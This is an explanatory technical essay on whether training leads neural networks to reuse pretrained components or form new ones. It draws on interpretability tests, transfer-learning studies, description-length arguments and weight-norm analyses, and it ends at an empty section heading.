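# Why trained neural networks may reuse existing components rather than form new ones

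## The claim and what counts as reuse

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. An input enters as a list of numbers and passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by its weights, applies a simple non-linear step and passes the result on. The last layer produces an output, such as a label for an image or a probability for every possible next word in a text. The intermediate values are called activations, and they change with each input while the weights stay fixed.

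Training sets the weights. A loss function L measures how far the network's outputs lie from the desired ones, and gradient descent lowers it in many small steps, each of the form

w ← w − η ∇L(w),

where w stands for all the weights together, ∇L(w) for the slope of the loss with respect to each of them, and η for the step size. The rule contains no term for parts or functions. Whatever internal organisation a network ends up with is a by-product of these steps.

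Most large models are trained in several stages. Pretraining, the first and broadest, teaches a language model to predict how text continues in documents such as books, news articles, code and forum threads. The result is called a base model. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and continues training on a narrower task, usually with far less data. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. For language models, post-training means all training after pretraining, whether it uses supervised examples or reinforcement learning.

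A network with more weights than its task needs can fit the same data in many ways. For example, suppose a toy model has two weights, its output is w₁ + w₂, and its only target is 6. Every pair that sums to 6 fits perfectly, such as (3, 3) or (100, −94). Gradient descent on the squared error moves both weights by the same amount at every step, so a start at (5, 0) ends at (5.5, 0.5) and a start at (0, 5) ends at (0.5, 5.5). The starting point and the update rule determine which of the perfect fits the model reaches. Inductive bias is whatever, apart from the training data, makes a learner end at one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well. It includes the architecture, the update rule, any penalty on large weights and, for a network that has trained before, the weights it already has.

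Full-sized training runs show the same freedom. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained 46 small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) on arithmetic, and 29 of them made fewer than ten mistakes in a million questions. The accurate addition and mixed-arithmetic models all contained the same sub-tasks in the same order of dependence. But the models differed in how much redundancy they had and in which attention heads, the units that move information between positions in the text, performed each sub-task.

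### The claim

A trained network can meet a new objective by using mechanisms it already has or by adding separate ones. In *The Persona Selection Model*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) wrote that deep learning "likely has an inductive bias towards reuse of existing mechanisms". In their view, training tends to adapt existing mechanisms that can serve the new objective rather than learn equivalents from scratch. They argue from simplicity that reuse is an easy and effective way to fit the new data. The claim, which they state only as likely, is one step in a longer argument about the characters that language models simulate.

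A bias from pretraining also does not prevent a network from forming new components. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, analyse an idealised task that depends on m + 1 features, of which pretraining has supplied m. They prove that if the output weights update much faster than the hidden ones, fine-tuning learns the missing feature and keeps the old m. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the input dimension, however many features pretraining supplied, and the same number is not enough from a random start. Here the bias from pretraining helps the network form a new feature. The existence of such a bias is hardly in doubt, and *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (2023) derives it as an explicit penalty for some networks, but that is not enough to establish a preference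 for reuse. How far the bias favours old components over new ones remains an open question.

Marks and colleagues illustrate the idea with vertebrate forelimbs. Various species inherited the same basic arrangement of forelimb bones from a common ancestor, and evolution adapted it to different purposes rather than producing a second, independent version within the same organism. The pretrained model corresponds to the ancestor, and post-training to the later modification.

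The comparison clarifies the two alternatives, which are altering the old structure and building a rival beside it, but it is not evidence about gradient descent. Evolution works through inherited variation and selection across generations, and an animal must spend food and growth on an extra limb. Gradient descent changes all the weights of one network together, using computed slopes, and a large network may have idle capacity in which a second mechanism would use almost no resources needed elsewhere. Whether a second mechanism takes more resources than altering the first is the point in dispute, and anatomy cannot settle it. The forelimb was also chosen as an example because it turned out to be a case of reuse.

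### Components, and what retraining can do to them

A component is a part of a trained network with an identifiable function. Researchers look for components at three levels. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that represents some property of the input or the upcoming output. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out a computation. A skill is an ability visible in the network's behaviour, regardless of the internal mechanism that produces it.

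Suppose a network has learned to add, so that 6 and 8 give 14. Its sum feature is a direction along which the activations shift as the sum grows. Its adding circuit, or adder, consists of the units that read the two numbers and write their sum. Its skill is getting sums right. Now someone trains the same network to compute averages, so that 6 and 8 should give 7.

Reuse means that a component formed for one task contributes causally to another, with the same function or an adapted one. In the simplest case, the adder keeps producing 14 and the network forms only a small extra step that halves it. If the network had already learned to halve numbers and training only connects the adder to the halver, this is recombination, in which existing components are used in an order or arrangement not trained before. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, distinguish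 reuse from composition, because a network can chain modules together and still keep two copies of one of them, and it can use the same weights twice without chaining anything.

In adaptation, the old component changes its function. The adder's weights shift until it outputs 7 directly on averaging problems. Quirke and colleagues produced a real case by copying the weights of an accurate addition model into a larger network and training that network on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. In one sample network, they followed 48 inherited nodes (a node is a head or layer at one position in the text). Addition used 42 of them, subtraction with a positive answer used 40, and subtraction with a negative answer used 29, so many nodes served two or three of these tasks. Nodes that had computed the sum of two digits typically came to compute their difference as well. The networks learned worse when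 the experimenters reset the inherited weights to their original values every 100 steps, so the old parts were more useful when they were free to change.

Duplication means that the network forms a second component for a function it already has. To compute averages, for example, a second adder feeds the halving step, and the first adder is not used. In a fourth outcome, the network might compute the average as a + (b − a)/2, which halves a difference and never forms the sum a + b. It would then have formed a new component without duplicating an existing one.

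There is no sharp line between adapting an existing component and forming a new one. *Visualizing Transfer Learning* (2020) follows image networks from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects, to a dataset of faces. Some detectors of facial features descend directly from earlier detectors. Most units in the higher layers looked quite different before and after, which suggests that the network learned those face features during the transfer. Yet each channel kept its spatial scale, and a unit that keeps its scale but detects something different could be counted as either adapted or new. A workable criterion is to count a component as adapted if its old function helps explain its new one. An adder that now outputs half-sums meets this criterion, but a group of units that once added and now detects punctuation does not, even though it occupies the same place in the network.

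### What resembles reuse

Unchanged weights are the most common false sign of reuse. If the adder's weights are identical before and after the training on averages, the network may be using the adder, or it may be computing averages with other weights. *Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) compared ImageNet models fine-tuned on retinal photographs and chest X-rays with models trained from random weights. The lowest layers of large networks changed little from either start. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the similarity between two models' lowest layers at the start largely predicted their similarity after training (R² of 0.75 and 0.84 in two comparisons), and one of those comparisons involved only random starts. A random start contains nothing to reuse, so unchanged weights alone are mainly evidence that the network was larger than the task required.

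Two tasks may also share components only near the network's input and output. Computing a sum and computing an average both involve reading and writing digits, so some units near the input and output will serve both tasks even if the arithmetic in between is entirely separate. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add and multiply using the same input and output units, and found that the two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the hidden ones. They conclude that common inputs and outputs drive sharing more than the similarity of the operations does. Overlap therefore needs measuring layer by layer, because a single figure for the whole network would hide these differences.

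A pretrained network often learns a new task faster or better than an untrained one, but this alone doesn't show that it reuses components. Part of the gain can come from the scale of the pretrained weights. Raghu and colleagues report that keeping only this scaling, without the features, can speed up training considerably. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) reports a similar result with shuffled images, which lose their high-level visual content but keep their pixel statistics. Pretrained weights still made optimisation faster on these images.

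The usual control, a statistics-matched start, replaces each block of pretrained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, which preserves the scale but destroys the learned structure. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) compares full weight transfer with this control and with ordinary random weights. On the dataset closest to ImageNet, a set of skin images, every model showed signs of feature reuse. Transformers depended on reuse far more than convolutional networks, whose small gains on some other datasets came largely from the mean and variance of the pretrained weights.

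*From Natural Images to Medical Scans* (Georgiou, Kakogeorgiou and Brüningk, 2026) applies the control to image generators. Starting from a generator of natural photographs improved the quality score of generated scans by 21 to 34% in models that work directly on pixels, and none of several reinitialisation schemes recovered the benefit. The benefit therefore came from something learned during pretraining beyond the scale of the weights. This result does not identify a component or what it does, which requires intervening inside the network.

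### Testing for reuse

Suppose researchers have the network from before and after training on averages, have located the adder in the old network, and know that the retrained one can still add. The table gives what five tests would show. This assumes the simple case, where an adapted adder outputs the half-sum directly whenever the problem is an average.

| Test | Adder reused unchanged | Adder adapted | Adder duplicated |
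|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the original adder | Sums and averages both fail | Sums and averages both fail | Sums fail, averages survive |
| Restore the adder's old weights | Averages stay correct | The average of 2 and 4 comes out as 6 | Averages stay correct |
| Insert the adder's output for 6 + 8 while the network averages 2 and 4 | 7 | 14 | 3 |
| Compare the parts used for sums and for averages | The averaging parts include the whole adder | The averaging parts include most of the adder | Overlap near chance outside the first and last layers |
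| Push the activations two units along the old sum direction | The average rises by 1 | The average rises by 2 | No change, if the second adder writes along another direction |

The most direct test of reuse is to set a component's output to zero and measure performance on both tasks. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to the nearest thing to the invented adder in a real language model. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" by ordinary addition. It computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then maps 14 to February, and it handles weekdays and hours the same way. The paper identified 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of the layer, that do the adding. Removing them cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. The neurons that mattered for months, weekdays and hours were all among these 28, apart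 from one stray neuron that the paper set aside.

Removing part of a network can make that part seem more or less important to a task than it is. Zeroing it can hurt performance merely by feeding later layers values outside those they received in training, a risk that Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) call disruption in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. A part can also seem unimportant because the network has spare copies of it. In one of their networks, Quirke and colleagues found a group of heads that delivers the "borrow" in subtraction. Replacing the activity of the whole group flipped the answer digit every time, but replacing that of a single head did almost nothing, so a researcher who removed heads one at a time would have concluded that each was idle. Researchers therefore need to remove the whole adder before they can treat a network's remaining ability to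 compute averages as evidence of duplication.

**Restoration.** Putting the old weights back can tell an unchanged adder from an adapted one, which removal cannot do because the model fails at averages either way. Georgiou and colleagues take a fully fine-tuned model, return one block at a time to its pretrained weights and measure how far quality drops. A large drop means the model relies on the changes to that block. A small drop is ambiguous, because the old version may still do the job or the block may do nothing. As the table shows, restoration gives the same result for a reused adder and an idle one, so it has to be combined with removal.

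In an activation swap, the researcher records a component's activations on one problem and inserts them while the network works on another. The reuse hypothesis predicts a specific wrong answer, which simply damaging the component would be unlikely to produce. Feucht and colleagues inserted the internal state from "6 + 8 =" into questions about months and looked for February, the 14th month counting from January. Swaps from addition gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time on each of the three kinds of calendar and clock question. For months, they did so about as often as the model answers correctly without a swap. In the reverse direction, inserting the state from "six months after August" into an addition problem made the model answer 14. Across all the month questions, more than 60% of these reverse swaps produced the predicted sum, counting cases where the answer was exactly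 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14.

A successful swap shows that two tasks use the same encoding at the point of insertion, but not whether the same components produced it. Two separate adders would also pass if they delivered their results to the same place in the same format. Csordás and colleagues warn of this when they compare units to wires, which different sets of weights may use at different times. In the table, the duplicated adder yields 3 only because the swap changes the first adder's output alone. For Llama, there is stronger evidence of reuse than the swaps, because the researchers also traced the sums to the same neurons.

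**Overlap against chance.** If a network has N units and two tasks use m and n of them, two random selections would have mn/N units in common on average. Say the network has 1,000 units, sums use 100 and averages use 150. Chance alone gives 15 common units. If averages use the entire adder plus 50 units for halving, the number is 100. Csordás and colleagues use two measures that behave differently here. Intersection over union divides the common units by all units that either task uses, 100/150 or 0.67. Intersection over minimum divides by the smaller set and gives 1, the mark of one task's machinery lying wholly inside the other's. (They count weights where this example counts units.)

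To find the sets, they freeze the network and train an on/off switch for every weight, with a penalty for leaving switches on, until little remains beyond what one task needs. Inverting the switches then removes that task's weights and leaves the rest. They tried this on networks that had learned two additions, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs. A recurrent network without its weights for the first pair scored 2% on that pair and still 100% on the second, so it had formed two adders. Those networks learned both sums together from the beginning, so the result shows that duplication happens, but not what a network does when it already has one adder.

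The simple chance formula overstates reuse, because some units matter to almost every task and important units cluster in certain layers. A fairer comparison uses random sets of the same size from the same layers. Li and colleagues selected eight heads using artificial strings of symbols, then removed them while the model judged which of two statements had more reports in its favour. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, against 0.8 for matched random sets. Researchers still have no agreed score for circuit overlap. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) report a large overlap between two language tasks but say they have no exact way to quantify it.

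**Steering** adds a chosen direction to a network's activations. If v represented one unit of sum in the old network, the researcher replaces an activation h in the retrained network with h + 2v and measures the change in the network's output, the average. A rise of 1 means that the network still reads the old direction as a sum and halves it. Because v comes from before the retraining, this result links the retrained network to the old one. Feucht and colleagues ran a cross-task version within a single model, where directions fitted only on addition shifted answers about months, weekdays and hours to the intended targets. They had to scale up the steering tenfold, which they take as a sign that the directions may not fully control the later computation. Like swapping, steering gives evidence about features but doesn't identify the circuit that produces them.

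The Llama findings are also limited as evidence for the general claim because they concern one finished network. They do not establish that the adder existed before the model could answer questions about months, and the two skills may have developed together in pretraining. Showing that a network reused an old component for a new objective requires its weights from before and after the objective changed.

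The available tools may also make reuse look more common than it is. Marks and colleagues raise the possibility that representations carried over from pretraining are easier to interpret than those formed later, in which case researchers will keep finding reuse because it is what they can detect. If a network had learned to compute averages as a + (b − a)/2, removing the adder or steering along the old sum direction would not affect its averages. Those results would rule out reuse of the adder but would not reveal the new mechanism. Finding it would require a search that starts from the averages themselves.

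## When reuse is the simpler solution

Marks and colleagues argue for reuse from simplicity. Written out in full, the argument needs three premises:

- Training favours solutions with short descriptions.
- After pretraining, the length that matters is that of the new solution given the old network.
- Pointing to existing components takes fewer bits than specifying new ones.

The claim about pointing is the easiest to check, because most of it is arithmetic.

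### Counting the bits

An object's description length is the number of bits in a message that lets a receiver rebuild it exactly, using a code that sender and receiver have agreed on. If the code is a general programming language, the length of the shortest such message is the object's Kolmogorov complexity, written K(f) for a function f. No algorithm can compute K(f) in general, so researchers choose a practical code and report the length it gives.

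The conditional description length K(f | w₀) is the length of the shortest message that specifies f to a receiver who already has the old network's weights, w₀. The message can refer to parts of that network instead of describing them in full.

Suppose the old network is a library of 10,000 components, and a new task needs two functions that take 1,000 bits each to write out. Picking one item out of 10,000 takes log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits, so two pointers take about 27 bits. Writing both functions from scratch takes 2,000 bits. In both cases, the message must also describe how the two functions connect to each other and to the rest of the network. If that takes 100 bits, the total is about 127 bits with reuse and 2,100 without. If the library were a million times larger, the two pointers would still take only about 66 bits.

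The difference of 1,973 bits is the most that reuse can afford to spend on making the old components fit. When the new function is simple, there is much less to spend. Say the new task is to flag arithmetic problems whose first number is even. A new rule that reads the last digit might take 20 bits. The old network can already test whether the sum of two numbers is even, and an adapter that replaces the second number with zero would make that test do the job. If the adapter takes 40 bits, reuse costs 53 bits with the pointer, and the new rule is shorter. In general, reusing one component is shorter when

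log₂ N + a < ℓ,

where N is the number of components in the library, a the length of the adapter and ℓ the length of the new function. The argument therefore favours reusing complicated components much more than trivial ones.

The amount of data matters too, because an old component may fit the new task only roughly. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, write the total cost of a solution p as

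L(p) + n · D(p).

Here L(p) is the length of the solution's description, n is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example needed to encode the correct answers with p's predictions rather than the true probabilities. If the reused pair takes 127 bits to describe and adds 0.01 bits per example, while the new pair takes 2,100 bits and adds none, reuse requires fewer total bits below 197,300 examples and the new pair requires fewer above that. On this argument, fine-tuning on a large dataset should produce more new components than fine-tuning on a small one.

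Counting bits gives a weaker argument against duplication, because the result depends on the code used to describe the network. In a programming language, if the receiver already has the old network, an instruction to copy component 4,217 and attach the copy elsewhere is almost as short as an instruction to use the original. A second adder therefore takes only a few more bits to describe than sharing the first. Gradient descent has no copy instruction, so it would have to build the second adder weight by weight.

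### The argument in terms of weights

A code based on weights comes from PAC-Bayes bounds, a family of guarantees in learning theory about how well a trained model will do on new examples. Before seeing the data, one fixes a prior P, a probability distribution over weights. Training leads to a second distribution, the posterior Q. For losses between 0 and 1, a standard form of the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m training examples:

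expected loss ≤ training loss + √[ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / 2m ].

Both losses are averages over networks drawn from Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior, and it is the bound's complexity term. Now let P be a Gaussian centred on the pretrained weights w₀ and Q a Gaussian centred on the new weights w, with the same variance σ² for every weight. Then

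KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖² / 2σ².

The numerator is the sum of the squared changes in all the weights. σ is the size of the random noise that Q adds to each weight. A larger σ gives a smaller value for the same weight changes, but the network must still work when its weights are imprecise. The formula is the average over Q of the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities. At a point u, that logarithm is (‖u − w₀‖² − ‖u − w‖²)/2σ². For a network with d weights, the first squared distance averages ‖w − w₀‖² + dσ² and the second averages dσ², so the dσ² terms cancel and leave ‖w − w₀‖²/2σ².

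With σ = 0.01, the penalty for moving one weight by 0.1 is 50 nats, or about 72 bits. Moving 100 weights by 0.01 each gives the same penalty, because it depends on the total squared movement, regardless of how many weights share it. Forming a large new component usually requires a lot of movement, while connecting to an existing one may require little. But extensively rebuilding an old component can incur a larger penalty than forming a small new one.

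The bound requires that the choice of w₀ did not depend on the new examples, a condition that fails if the pretraining text contained them. The bound also does not predict which solution training will find. Gradient descent can still reach a solution far from w₀, although the guarantee there is weaker. The explicit penalties that researchers have derived for some networks can differ from the distance to w₀.

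Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, computed a bound of this family for a real language model, using description length in place of the Gaussian distance. They counted only the bits needed to describe the update to someone who already has the base model, Qwen3.5-4B. The updates took between 3,426 bits, for programming, and 7,987 bits, for writing database queries, so each new skill can be described in less than a kilobyte given the old network. Storing the whole model at 16 bits per weight would take about 64 billion bits. For mathematics, an update of 7,726 bits, with 456,285 training problems, lowers the guaranteed accuracy by roughly 8 percentage points. Even after such deductions, the guaranteed accuracy exceeded the base model's accuracy by 9 to 51% across the four subjects.

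However, ordinary training did not produce those short descriptions. Zhu and colleagues first trained a teacher by reinforcement learning with a much larger update, then trained a student with only 3,984 adjustable numbers to imitate it. The student kept 84 to 97% of the teacher's performance and was on average 14,796 times more compressible, so a far shorter solution of nearly the same quality existed.

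### Whether training favours short descriptions

Much of the evidence for a simplicity bias comes from networks without pretraining. According to *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024), Vallé-Pérez and colleagues sampled random weights for untrained networks and found a bias towards simple Boolean functions (functions of zeros and ones). That bias lies in how weights map to functions, and it exists before gradient descent begins.

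Depth also seems to bias networks towards simple solutions. In *Parsimonious Principles of Deep Neural Networks*, Huh (2024) trained networks of various depths to reproduce linear functions of rank 1 to 64, where rank is the number of independent directions a function uses. Shallow networks fitted the functions perfectly. Deeper networks did worse as depth and rank increased, although they could represent the same functions. Huh takes this as a sign that depth favours low-rank solutions, but allows that another optimisation method might have fitted the functions.

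These experiments concern K(f), the length of a solution described from scratch. The argument for reuse depends on K(f | w₀), the length of a solution described given an old network. A bias towards solutions with low K(f) does not guarantee a bias towards solutions with low K(f | w₀).

Marty and colleagues tested a description-length theory by training networks to classify images of handwritten digits as below or above five. The networks could use the digit's shape or its colour, which matched the answer only part of the time but was easier to learn. In another version, a small watermark at the edge of the image was more informative than the shape but harder to learn. The researchers estimated each feature's description length and computed the dataset size at which the solution with the shortest total description should change from one feature to the next. The predicted sizes had a correlation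 of 0.976 with the sizes at which the networks switched, although the networks switched gradually and the theory predicted sudden changes.

This is good evidence, but much depends on how Marty and colleagues measured length. They used prequential coding, in which a model predicts each new batch of answers before training on it. The final model's description length is the total extra loss along the way, compared with the final model's loss on the same batches. By this measure, a solution is simple if the network learns it from few examples, so it is almost true by definition that training favours short descriptions. It remains open whether networks need fewer examples to learn a solution that reuses old components, and counting pointers cannot answer that.

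When simplicity is measured by the number of bits needed to write down the network itself, the evidence suggests that standard training does not favor the simpler solution. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) trained networks on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by an exact rule. Some networks started from weights that already solved the task perfectly. Training moved these networks away from the perfect solution, whether it penalized the absolute size of the weights (L1), penalized their squares (L2) or used no penalty. An objective that included description length selected the perfect solutions instead. This weakens the reuse argument in particular, because a network that starts out perfect already has every component it needs. However, many fine-tuning tasks tolerate approximations, whereas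 in formal languages a slightly inaccurate counter eventually fails on long strings.

*Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) reports that, on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, networks chosen for their short descriptions reached the best possible loss on both training and test data. Replacing the description-length term with an L1 or L2 penalty gave worse networks. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) explains why gradient descent cannot minimise description length directly. L1 and L2 penalties change smoothly as the weights change, but the surface for description length is highly irregular and "hostile to gradient methods". For example, a weight of 1/2 takes few bits to write as a fraction and 5,013/10,000 takes many, although the two are nearly equal.

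The choice of programming language also affects the comparison between reuse and new components. A function's Kolmogorov complexities in two languages differ by at most a constant that is the same for every function. But that constant can be thousands of bits, enough to reverse both the 33-bit advantage of the even-number rule and the 1,973-bit advantage of the two pointers. Nobody has established which language, if any, gives complexities that predict the behaviour of gradient descent on large networks.

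*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) offers a better argument for measuring description length from the old network. Donoway and colleagues imagine a sender and a receiver who start with identical copies of a model. The sender transmits the training answers one at a time, encoded with the model's current predictions, and both sides update their copies in the same way after each answer. Answers to which the starting model already gives high probability take almost no bits to send, so the number of bits needed for learning depends on what the model could already do. Picking the right rule from m candidates that the model already has takes log₂ m bits, or 10 bits for 1,024 rules. Donoway and colleagues call this eliciting an ability, as opposed to teaching one. They give theorems and toy models, and leave the measurements to a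 companion paper.

Weight decay, a common training penalty, pulls every weight towards zero, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on zero instead of w₀. It therefore penalises keeping an old component as much as building a new one of the same size. If fine-tuning continues long enough and the old task has disappeared from the data, weight decay will gradually shrink the weights of an unused adder. Most fine-tuning is short and takes small steps, so the network stays near w₀ and the conditional length is a fair approximation, but it is less reliable for long runs.

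### How small an effective update can be

If new behaviour has a short description given the old network, a small change to the weights should be enough to produce it. Researchers first studied this by measuring intrinsic dimension. They set the weights to w = w₀ + Pz, where w₀ is the starting weights and P is a fixed random matrix, and trained only z, a short list of numbers. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest length of z that reaches a set share, often 90%, of the performance of training all the weights. Chunyuan Li and others proposed the measure in 2018, and Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta applied it to fine-tuning language models in 2020.

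Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, turned the idea into a standard tool in 2021. It freezes each weight matrix W and trains a correction AB, the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, while a rank-1 correction to it has 8,192 trainable numbers. Even a rank-1 LoRA, the smallest possible, trains about 3 million parameters when applied throughout an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

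*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) trained far fewer numbers. Its method, TinyLoRA, finds the directions along which each existing weight matrix acts most strongly and trains a few numbers that control how these directions mix. Many matrices can share the same numbers. With 13 trained numbers, or 26 bytes, reinforcement learning brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, while supervised training reached 83%. The paper's text gives the model's score before this training as 76%, but its results table lists 88.2%, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The gain is clearer on harder problems, where training 13 numbers raised the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3 to 50.1, and training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2.

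TinyLoRA's corrections can only read from and write to directions that the original matrices already use, so its success is evidence that recombining those directions is enough for a large part of the gain. But Morris and colleagues imposed that restriction, and an unrestricted network might do something else.

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models from before and after reinforcement learning in which every weight was free to change. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights had not changed. The figure was 86.0% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went through more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning straight from its base model. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15% of weights unchanged. The researchers then repeated two of the reinforcement-learning runs, training only the weights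 that had changed the first time. On average, the new models did at least as well as those from the first runs, and over 90% of their weights had the same values.

An update that changes few weights can still take many bits to describe. If 14% of the weights change and they follow no predictable pattern, identifying them takes about 0.58 bits for every weight in the model, or about 580 million bits per billion weights. In a model with hundreds of billions of weights, 14% also leaves plenty of room for new circuits. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes were spread over nearly all the matrices, and that the average rank of the updates was above 99% of the maximum in the four models for which they report it. Measured by rank, as in LoRA, these updates are about as complex as they can be.

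The pattern turns out to be partly predictable. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, use a quantity called the diagonal Fisher, Fᵢ, which measures how sensitive the model's own answers are to weight i. They prove that

|gᵢ| ≤ s · √Fᵢ,

where gᵢ is the expected gradient for that weight and s depends on the training signal. In reinforcement learning, s is the typical spread of the rewards for answers to the same prompt, and it is at most 0.5 when every reward is 0 or 1. A weight that barely affects the model's answers can therefore only receive a small expected gradient.

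To test whether Fisher values identify useful weights, Zhang and colleagues selected the 0.1% of weights with the highest values in Qwen3-1.7B-Base before any training, and froze the rest. Reinforcement learning on mathematics still achieved 85.21% of the gain from training all the weights. With 5% of the weights it achieved 98.82%, and random selections of the same sizes did much worse. A model can therefore learn largely by changing weights that its answers already depended on. This fits reuse well, though changing a highly sensitive weight can also help form a new component.

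### Why a small update does not prove reuse

The training signal itself may keep updates small. A reward that only marks an answer right or wrong carries at most one bit per episode, and less when the result is predictable. A model that succeeds 90% of the time receives about 0.47 bits per episode. Even with perfect use of every reward, learning the two 1,000-bit functions from the library example would take at least 2,000 episodes, while learning the two pointers would take 27. If the rewards contained little information, even a learner with no preference between old and new components would end up with a small update.

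Supervised examples contain far more information than reinforcement learning provides, much of it irrelevant. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training needs larger updates because the model has to absorb the incidental details of written solutions along with the method. Mukherjee and colleagues likewise trace sparse updates mainly to training on answers close to what the model would already write. On either account, the contrast between reinforcement learning and supervised training reflects the data more than any bias towards reuse. Part of the sparsity may also be numerical, since Mukherjee and colleagues count a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. Zhang and colleagues cite work that links sparsity to limited numerical precision and to the choice of optimiser.

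The reward limit alone does not explain the 13-number result. The GSM8K run scored about 90,000 answers, so its rewards could have carried up to 90,000 bits, far more than the 208 bits the trained numbers held. Those 208 bits are still enough for ten new rules of 20 bits each, so an update this small leaves room for short new components but not long ones.

Small updates and unchanged weights also occur in networks that start from random weights. Chunyuan Li and others found that far fewer trainable numbers than weights were enough to train these networks too, so part of the effect must come from the size of the network rather than from reuse.

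Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change the style of its answers, for instance by writing longer solutions. That would count as reuse. They also note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama models generally needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance. If the Qwen models were partly recalling familiar problems, the result with 13 numbers is weak evidence about how a network learns a skill that is new to it.

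Learning the output format can also raise a model's score. On Zhu and colleagues' database task, which scores malformed answers −1, wrong ones 0 and correct ones 1, the average rose from 0.04 to 0.64. The model had to put its final query inside specific tags, so some of that rise may come from learning to use them. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself, because a model learns a format quickly and the early gain can be mistaken for a new ability.

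## The weight cost of old and new features

Solutions can also be compared by the size of their weights, usually measured as the sum of the squared weights, or by how far those weights are from the ones the network already had. Gradient descent changes weights directly, so these measures reflect training more closely than a count of bits does. For some small networks, researchers can derive which solution training will reach among those that fit the data perfectly.

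Weight decay makes the cost explicit. It adds (μ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, where μ sets the strength of the penalty, so each step becomes

w ← (1 − ημ) w − η ∇L(w).

Among solutions that fit the data equally well, training therefore drifts towards those with small weights.

Gradient descent can favour small changes even without such a term. In the toy model with output w₁ + w₂ and target 6, it moved the weights from (5, 0) to (5.5, 0.5). The squared changes add up to 0.5, less than for any other perfect fit, whereas changing only the first weight would have given 1. But in a network with several layers, the weights multiply each other, and gradient descent no longer stops at the nearest fit. Researchers then have to work out what quantity, if any, it minimises.

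In *Implicit Regularization of Multi-Task Learning and Finetuning in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2023), later revised as *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, Lindsey and Lippl did this for two ways of teaching a network two tasks. The network either learns an auxiliary task and the main task at the same time, which is called joint training, or pretrains on the auxiliary task and then fine-tunes on the main one.

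### Sharing a feature between two tasks

Take a hidden unit that detects one feature. An input weight w brings the feature in, and two output weights, v_aux and v_main, pass it on to the two tasks. Each task uses the feature with a strength, or coefficient, that is a product of weights: β_aux = w·v_aux and β_main = w·v_main. Doubling w and halving both output weights leaves the coefficients the same, so many sets of weights compute the same function. Their squares add up to

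w² + (β_aux² + β_main²)/w².

This sum is smallest when w² = √(β_aux² + β_main²), and it then equals twice that square root. Adding up over all features gives the penalty for joint training:

2 Σ √(β_aux² + β_main²).

If two tasks each need a feature with coefficient 1, the weight cost is 2√2, or about 2.83, when they share one feature. With two separate features, the weight cost is 2 for each, or 4 in total. Sharing lowers the weight cost because both tasks use the same input weight, and the reduction grows with the number of tasks. For a hundred such tasks, the weight cost is 20 with one shared feature and 200 with separate ones.

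The same formula holds for ReLU networks, whose hidden units output zero whenever their total input is negative. Here w is the length of the vector of a unit's input weights. Two units can detect exactly the same feature, so the comparison covers duplication. Two copies of a feature, one for each task, have a weight cost of 4, compared with 2.83 for one shared copy. The second copy adds as much weight cost as the first, whereas it would add less to a count of bits.

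The penalty still allows redundancy. Two identical units that each serve both tasks at half strength also have a total penalty of 2.83. The penalty is higher when each task has its own separate copy.

All of this assumes that training ends at the solution with the smallest weights. Weight decay favours smaller weights, and theorems support the assumption for some losses. Lindsey and Lippl adopt it as an approximation for joint training with squared error. They checked it on ReLU networks trained on two tasks that shared six features. Joint training produced a lower penalty than training a separate network for each task, although it did not minimise the penalty exactly.

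### Fine-tuning from pretrained features

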